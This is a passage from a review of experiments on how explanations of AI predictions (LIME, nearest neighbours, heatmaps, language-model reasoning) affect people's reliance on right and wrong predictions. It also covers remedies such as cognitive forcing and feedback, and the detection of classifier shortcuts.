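With LIME, people agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct label at first and then found reasons for the model's wrong label. One physician started to say a beat was not normal, noticed the model had labelled it normal, and then pointed to a small spike and an ordinary slope that could justify the label. The highlights did little to prevent this because they showed a place in the signal but not what mattered about it. One participant asked whether the model was responding to the height or the width of the highlighted part.

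Neighbours gave people something they could check against their medical knowledge, such as the missing wave in the earlier example.

The experiment was small, with only 56 judgements of wrong predictions for each display. Individual results varied widely, and the researchers reported no significance test. Nobody saw the predicted label without an explanation, so we can't tell how much LIME worsened people's judgements and how much neighbours improved them. People who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often asked for more information about the patient instead of choosing another label, so less agreement doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses.

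The editor added no measurable gain, although ten participants used it to test hypotheses. One expected that stretching a narrow beat would make the model treat it as more normal, and became more confident in the original label when this happened. But correctly predicting the model's response shows only that someone understands the model, which may still be wrong about the beat. The medical students often couldn't think of a hypothesis to test. Since everyone used the editor last, practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

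### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, in which 320 people recruited online judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and a confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images with the predicted label. About half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

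Neighbours had opposite effects on the two tasks. On ImageNet, people who saw them judged 76.08% of labels correctly, compared with 72.44% for people who saw only the confidence score. On dogs, people who saw neighbours did worse, at 57.20% compared with 61.71%, and the difference was statistically significant. On ImageNet, the paper reports a significant advantage for neighbours over two of the three kinds of heatmap, but not over confidence scores alone.

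These averages include adversarial images, which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives separate results for unaltered photographs, from which we can calculate the gaps:

| Task and display | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
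| ImageNet, Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 40.6% | 48.5 |
| ImageNet, three neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM heatmap | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 |
| Dogs, three neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

Showing people nearest neighbours helped them accept more right labels and reject more wrong ones on ImageNet. On dog images, it led people to accept more right labels but also more wrong ones, and the increase was twice as large for the wrong labels.

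Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on whether people can see a mismatch between the photograph and the neighbours. When the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, the three neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. When it confused a Bernese mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph. People who said they knew a breed did no better with neighbours than people who didn't, perhaps because knowing a breed is not enough to tell it from a similar one.

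Heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet. One of the three kinds outlined the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. People who saw it scored 72.06%, about the same as those who saw Grad-CAM (72.58%), so the information Grad-CAM takes from the classifier seems to have added very little.

The harm on dogs depended on how often the classifier was wrong. It had mislabelled half of the unaltered photographs, a far higher share than in the original collection. When the researchers weighted the results to match the original frequencies, people were most accurate with neighbours (82.88%). This was the only display with which they beat a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 (81.14%). The main reason is that people with neighbours accepted 97% of the correct, high-confidence labels, compared with 87% for people who saw only the score. A display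 can therefore make people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones and still raise their accuracy, as long as wrong labels are rare.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three common automatic tests could predict how accurate people would be when using a heatmap. Each test measures how well the heatmap matches a box someone has drawn around the object. The correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so a good test result barely predicted whether the heatmap would help. The comparison used only correctly labelled photographs, and the tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Other tests may predict human performance better, but developers would have to show this in studies with people.

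### Giving reasons for one label or two

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models were more accurate than the people in several earlier experiments where explanations had appeared to help. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, and always following the model would have raised it further.

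Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants saw one of four main displays:

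- the model's answer and its confidence
- the same, with reasons for the answer
- the same, with reasons for the two highest-scoring answers
- an adaptive version, with reasons for one answer when confidence was high and for two when it was low.

For reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments because they found no method that could generate reasonable ones.

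People working without help judged 82% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 89% for people who saw the model's confidence without an explanation and 88% for people who saw reasons for the model's answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

Splitting the results by whether the model was right shows why. On beer reviews and the LSAT, reasons for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a pilot study on beer reviews, both the gain and the loss were smaller when people saw reasons for two labels. A reader who sees only a highlighted positive sentence may stop there and miss a negative ending, which the second set of highlights would have marked.

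The adaptive display was meant to combine the advantages of both. People agreed less often with low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The selection of reviews may be one reason. Each set of 50 reviews had eight wrong predictions, seven of them in the low-confidence half, so people saw reasons for both labels with nearly every wrong prediction. But they also saw them with 18 right predictions. Rejecting every low-confidence answer would have fixed seven errors and added 18, so people still had to work out which answers were wrong.

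Book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged one, people who saw reasons for its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the model's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants found out after each answer whether they were right. Bansal and colleagues suggested that people saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

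More recent experiments have also found that explanations can persuade people without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that used photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the system was right 75% of the time in either case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident, but their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanations and 48.8% after. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions.

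People may also barely read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. In one explanation they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who received it did not follow it. All of them had already chosen the same answer as the model, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the model's advice in 44.8% of cases.

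### Experiments with clinicians

Professionals might do better, since they know the subject and take such decisions seriously. In the largest test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

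| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased model, heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps could therefore still be useful, though even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the harm in place. These figures compare two models rather than right and wrong predictions, so we can't calculate an agreement gap from them.

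University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. To catch the error, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

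Heatmaps also added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans in an experiment summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and the summary doesn't give separate results for right and wrong predictions.

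Written explanations have had more promising results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI help. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning.

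Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped physicians identify the model's errors. Their figures for agreement support this only in comparison with the list:

| Format | Model's accuracy | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses | Gap (points) |
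|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 51 to 65 |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% | −5 to 24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 60 to 64 |

The figures are ranges because the paper reports results separately for correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. They accepted more right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, mainly when the explanation contained mistakes, but the model was also right more often in this format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting statistically for the model's accuracy, but the format had no significant effect in cases where all three formats were equally correct. The overall gain is weak evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors.

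The results for the list differ from those of the bird experiment, where showing several labels reduced over-reliance. This may be because the list put one diagnosis first, which people could read as a recommendation, and because it was often incomplete. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in four of those the right one wasn't on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggested that a list of five can seem complete and discourage physicians from considering other diagnoses.

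The most favourable recent result comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in patients' sleep recordings. A basic version of the AI assistance showed only the AI's marks, while a transparent version also showed attributions, confidence scores and the threshold for marking a disturbance. When the professionals used the AI to review their finished work, their median performance at finding individual disturbances was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the basic one.

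The task was realistic, with about 12 hours of recordings per participant, but only eight people took part. The benefit may have come from the confidence scores instead of the attributions. The researchers also measured the improvement against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI. The transparent version took longer to use, although seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

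### Where explanations help and where they hurt

Explanations seem to help most when they let people see the model's error. A physician can see that a heartbeat lacks a wave that its nearest neighbours have, and most people can see that a bird has the wrong colours. But few people can tell similar dog breeds apart from three photographs, and highlighting part of a heart recording doesn't show what the model found there. When people can check so little, the explanation mostly gives them another reason to agree with the model.

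Expertise helps only if the explanation is in a form that experts can use. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's answers uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In the X-ray experiment, however, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, even though the clinicians knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia.

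The type of explanation doesn't by itself determine how well people judge predictions. Neighbours did better than highlights on heartbeats, but Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the X-ray than with comparisons to typical examples. Which examples are shown may matter more. The heartbeat display included neighbours with every label, so people could see evidence against the prediction. The dog display included only neighbours with the predicted label, which can look similar to the photograph even when the prediction is wrong, because some breeds are alike.

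The model's accuracy also determines whether greater agreement is harmful. Suppose an explanation makes the loan officer accept an additional 5% of the right predictions and 10% of the wrong ones. The gap between her two acceptance rates shrinks by five points, whatever the model's accuracy. If the model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, she gains 4.5 correct decisions and loses one. If it is right about only 60, she gains three and loses four.

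## Why do explanations often raise trust in wrong predictions, and what helps?

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested a few displays on one or two tasks, so they don't show how much explanations help in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people classified cases correctly.

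### What explanations add on average

Because the experiments used different tasks, Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

d = (average score in one group − average score in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means one group is five points more accurate than the other.

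| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

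AI predictions with explanations would raise the loan officers' accuracy by about five points compared with working unaided, but adding explanations to the predictions would raise it by less than one point. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who sees explanations would score higher than a random person who sees only predictions about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

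Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, using criteria such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants from the analysis. The gain over AI alone was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk.

The types of explanation did not differ significantly either, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so the types may not be equally good. Each type also covers very different displays. The heartbeat and dog displays would both count as examples, although only the heartbeat display included neighbours with other labels.

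Pooled accuracy also can't show whether explanations make people accept more wrong predictions, because accepting more right ones can offset the damage.

### Three routes to overriding a model

To find out why people accept or reject a prediction, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

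Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same 16 with the model's predictions. They also saw LIME attributions for eight of the cases and, for the other eight, the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. The model was wrong about six of the 16 cases, three with each kind of explanation.

Participants overrode the model by three routes:

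- **A strong view of the answer.** One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **Doubts about the model's reasons.** Some participants thought, for example, that the model gave too little weight to age.
- **Signs that the prediction was unreliable.** The clearest sign was that the model had made errors on similar cases.

Any of these can also lead someone to reject a correct prediction. Participants who saw attributions sometimes abandoned a correct answer that the model had also given, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as a feature's exact weight.

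Adding up the published counts for both tasks gives these accuracies:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.4% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prediction with attributions | 87.7% | 20.5% | 62.5% |
| Prediction with two neighbours | 87.7% | 43.6% | 71.2% |

Attributions and neighbours helped equally when the model was right. When it was wrong, people shown attributions were less than half as accurate as they had been alone, while people shown neighbours did about as well as before. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the attributions rather than the prediction itself. Chen and colleagues called their numerical analysis exploratory because the sample was small and their study did not focus on testing hypotheses. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so the results may not apply to people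 without it.

The neighbours seem to have helped mainly by revealing the model's other errors. In 23 of the 78 wrong predictions shown with neighbours, the model had also mislabelled both neighbours. Participants judged 15 of these cases correctly on their own and 20 with the neighbours. On the other 55 wrong predictions, correct answers fell from 23 to 14. The model never mislabelled both neighbours when its prediction was right, so two mislabelled neighbours were a reliable warning, but most of the errors lacked it. A loan officer who sees similar past applicants should therefore also see what the model predicted for them.

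Attributions had no equally clear warning sign. Some participants said the coloured words in the biographies made them read less of the text. Participants with no strong view of the answer often deferred to the model if they found nothing wrong with its reasons.

The way people read attributions may add to the problem. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to work out what a model had predicted. All those who saw attributions for and against each label added them up, often counting only the largest. This is a sensible way to find the model's answer, but it can't show whether that answer is right. Shapley values, for example, add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline even when the prediction is wrong, so checking the sum will always seem to confirm the prediction.

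People's preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them. In Chen and colleagues' study, 11 participants preferred attributions and 10 preferred neighbours, but seven of the 11 who preferred attributions were more accurate with neighbours.

### Language models in place of participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried to reproduce this ranking with 14 language models instead of people. On the income task, people had been 71.1% accurate with neighbours, 61.1% with no AI and 60.6% with attributions. Each model's ranking correlated positively with the human one.

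This is weaker support than it seems, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. Only four of the models reproduced the human order exactly. The human order is also partly arbitrary, because the no-AI and attribution conditions were only half a point apart.

Kenny and colleagues left the biography task out of their main analysis because the language models were so accurate without advice that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. They recommend tests with language models as a complement to experiments with people, for example to choose which displays to test.

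### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

As the first section described, Fok and Weld argued that explanations help decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. To support this, they used 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether people with AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

- In five results, the explanation let people check the answer, and people with AI outperformed both.
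- In 21, the explanation did not allow this, and people with AI did not outperform both.
- In three, people with AI outperformed both although they could not check the answer, but they also did so without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. A new experiment, with the result predicted in advance, would be better evidence.

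Haag's pooled data can't test the claim directly, because Haag did not group the experiments by whether people could check the answer. But the small average gain is what one would expect if most explanations can't be checked, and the claim also fits the finding that the type of explanation accounts for little of the variation. Fok and Weld's examples show why the type might matter so little. Highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighting enthusiastic phrases in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, because the rest may be damning.

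Haag found a small gain in accuracy, but this doesn't refute Fok and Weld. Explanations may have raised accuracy just by making people agree more often with a model that was more accurate than they were, a problem Bansal and colleagues noticed in earlier experiments.

Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the claim. Participants can't verify what a person earns by looking at two similar people, yet those who were shown such neighbours outperformed both the model and their own unaided judgements. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can also help by revealing a serious flaw in the model, but they think this is rare. One reason is that a model can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Another is that people who spot a bad reason may reject an answer that is correct.

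Whether people can check an answer also depends on the question. A highlighted path can show that a maze has a way out. But to check which of three exits is nearest, people would need to see the shortest path to each. This is another reason to show evidence about several labels.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people, who judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an older language model, supplied the predictions and was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. Some participants saw only its predictions, and others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or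 extremely persuasive style.

People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral, reasonable-sounding paragraph explaining its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations produced a smaller increase, which tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found those unconvincing.

None of the three styles changed accuracy significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as of right ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. The explanations supported whatever the model had predicted, and they did not have to be weaker when the prediction was wrong.

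### Deciding before seeing the prediction

One remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these functions to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, including some who saw the suggestion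 and its explanation immediately and some who had no AI.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but they were still much less accurate than people who had never seen the wrong suggestion. The three ways of forcing them to think did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

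Total accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, so it must have hurt them when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to give lower ratings to the designs that best helped them resist wrong suggestions. If a lender introduced such a step, its officers might enter a hasty first answer just to get past it.

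Judging a case alone first doesn't completely protect people from wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues' participants had already judged every case alone. In 31 cases, they had answered correctly and later saw a wrong prediction with attributions. They kept the correct answer in only 13 of those cases. However, they often did not recognise the repeated cases or remember their earlier answers, so someone who has just written down an answer may be more likely to keep it.

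### Making answers cheaper to check

Forcing adds effort, but another approach is to make predictions easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the prediction without checking it. This could explain why highlights in a short review help so little.

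Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the path made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On mazes of 50 × 50 squares, people accepted wrong exits less often with the path, and their accuracy also seemed to increase. Solving a maze of that size is hard, but checking a path for walls is fairly easy.

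Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward separately. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path rather than a list of directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when people earned more for correct answers. This suggests that people accept wrong answers partly because checking doesn't seem worth the trouble, and not only because they are unable to think carefully.

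The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible error. When a loan model wrongly predicts "repay", the reasons shown may all be true. The lender can make some of these reasons quicker to check, for example by linking "steady job" to the supporting payslip. The officer could then catch a false entry in seconds, although she couldn't verify that the applicant will repay.

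### Learning from outcomes

People may also need to find out when a model is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 experiments from an earlier review. Only ten told participants the correct answer after each case.

They measured synergy, the standardised difference in performance between people with AI and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This standard is much harder to meet than Haag's, which compared people given explanations with people given only predictions.

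| Condition | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.94. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. In experiments without explanations, feedback was not clearly associated with synergy. Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, an officer might notice that the model is often wrong when the main reason it gives is a recently started job.

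None of the 74 experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

Feedback also isn't always enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Participants made only 20 decisions after practice, though, which may be too few to learn when a model fails. Bansal and colleagues also gave feedback in the experiment described earlier, and adding explanations to the model's confidence score brought no significant improvement.

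Feedback is especially hard to arrange for loans, because a default may happen years after the decision. The lender could instead let officers practise on old applications with known outcomes, but these include no rejected applicants, so officers would learn little about the model's mistaken rejections.

### Judging reliance by what was known at the time

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting a wrong prediction, so whether it occurred depends on how the case turns out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it when making the decision. Suppose two applicants have identical files, the model predicts that both will repay, and a loan officer accepts both predictions. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By this definition, the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although she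 had no way to tell them apart.

They propose strategy-graded reliance instead. A person should accept a prediction if, given what they know at the time, the model is more likely to be right than the person is. Suppose the officer judges about 70% of applicants like this one correctly, and the model about 80%. With no other information, she should accept the label "repay", and a later default would not make that a mistake. If she has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close, her own judgement may be better. Rejecting the prediction would then be reasonable even if the applicant eventually repaid.

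Outcome-graded reliance can also hide large differences in performance. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a model chooses among 1,000 labels and is right only 10% of the time. Two people can always tell whether the model is right, and they choose a label themselves when it is wrong. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, but their final accuracies are 82% and 55%.

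The agreement gap from the previous section is also based on outcomes, so it can be small even when people reason well. If right and wrong predictions look the same to the officer, even the best strategy gives an expected gap of 0. Berger and colleagues cite a similar criticism that some earlier experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the correct answer.

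Judging a strategy still requires outcomes, because only past cases can show the officer that she is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. If her estimates are wrong, a strategy that looks sensible will produce bad decisions. Over hundreds of loans, the lender can compare her results with the results of always following the model. To judge a single decision fairly, the lender also needs a record of what she knew when she made it.

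## Can a few explained cases show that a model uses the wrong cues?

A loan officer may doubt the whole model if an explanation gives the branch where the person applied as the main reason for "repay". The branch could be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

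Explanations seem a promising way to find shortcuts that test accuracy misses. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggested that in extreme cases a single explained image is enough to detect a shortcut.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

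They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, but the other two labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the photographs with LIME explanations.

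| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The students also didn't judge a classifier without this flaw, so we can't tell whether explanations would have made them distrust that one too. The flaw was unusually easy to find. It affected every prediction, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

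Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with separate groups. About 240 people studied 15 predictions from a similar classifier and then predicted its labels for new photographs. In the final round, people who had seen no explanations were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps and 61.4% for those who had seen sham heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier. The real heatmaps therefore helped people understand this model.

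However, none of the six methods tested helped people predict when another classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggested that this is because heatmaps show which parts of an input affect a classifier's prediction, but not which features it uses there. The same explanation fits the highlighted heart recordings. When the cue is snow, though, the location is enough to identify it.

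### Choosing which cases to explain

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method for selecting a varied set of cases to inspect SP-LIME. It has four steps.

1. Run LIME on all the available cases and record the size of each attribution, ignoring its sign.
2. Calculate the importance of each feature j as Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is its attribution in case i.
3. Choose the case whose explanation contains the features with the greatest total importance.
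4. Keep adding the case that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, until the set is as large as the person has time for.

Suppose the lender's model uses the branch as well as the three original features, and LIME gives these attributions:

| Applicant | Steady job | No late payments | Low debt | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
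| C | 0.47 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| **Importance** | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A and B tie for the highest total, with 2.00 each. If SP-LIME picks A, then B adds nothing, C adds 0.40 and D adds 0.90, so it picks D next. The officer sees the branch after two explanations, whereas two randomly chosen applicants would include D only half the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the two text classifiers described in the first section, with 100 people in each condition. People who saw SP-LIME's selection were much more likely than people who saw random texts to choose the classifier that worked on other web pages.

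The method gives more weight to features that matter in many cases, so a small selection can leave out a rare flaw. It also depends on LIME detecting the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues did not apply it to images, where a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

### Confirming a real shortcut

PASCAL VOC is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined one such classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through a model and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in the bottom left corner, and in some of them the heatmap highlighted the tag. The classifier's score on horses did not reveal this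 problem. It was 80.5% on the standard measure, almost the same as the 81.6% of a neural network that relied on the animals themselves.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from its picture, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when they added the tag.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers on chest X-rays in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. Heatmaps explaining the predictions often highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right. The researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative X-rays and, as a control, swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the predictions significantly more.

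The classifiers also lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. This drop is a useful warning sign, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that both datasets share. Differences in patient positioning were one such shortcut in their data.

Edits are important because a heatmap may highlight a tag that the model ignores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In one, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

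Only the first group of classifiers learned the shortcut. Their chance of ranking a random dog and a random cat in the right order fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark stopped predicting the label. Yet the heatmaps for all three groups gave watermarked areas about twice the average attribution. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3% of the variation between the first two groups.

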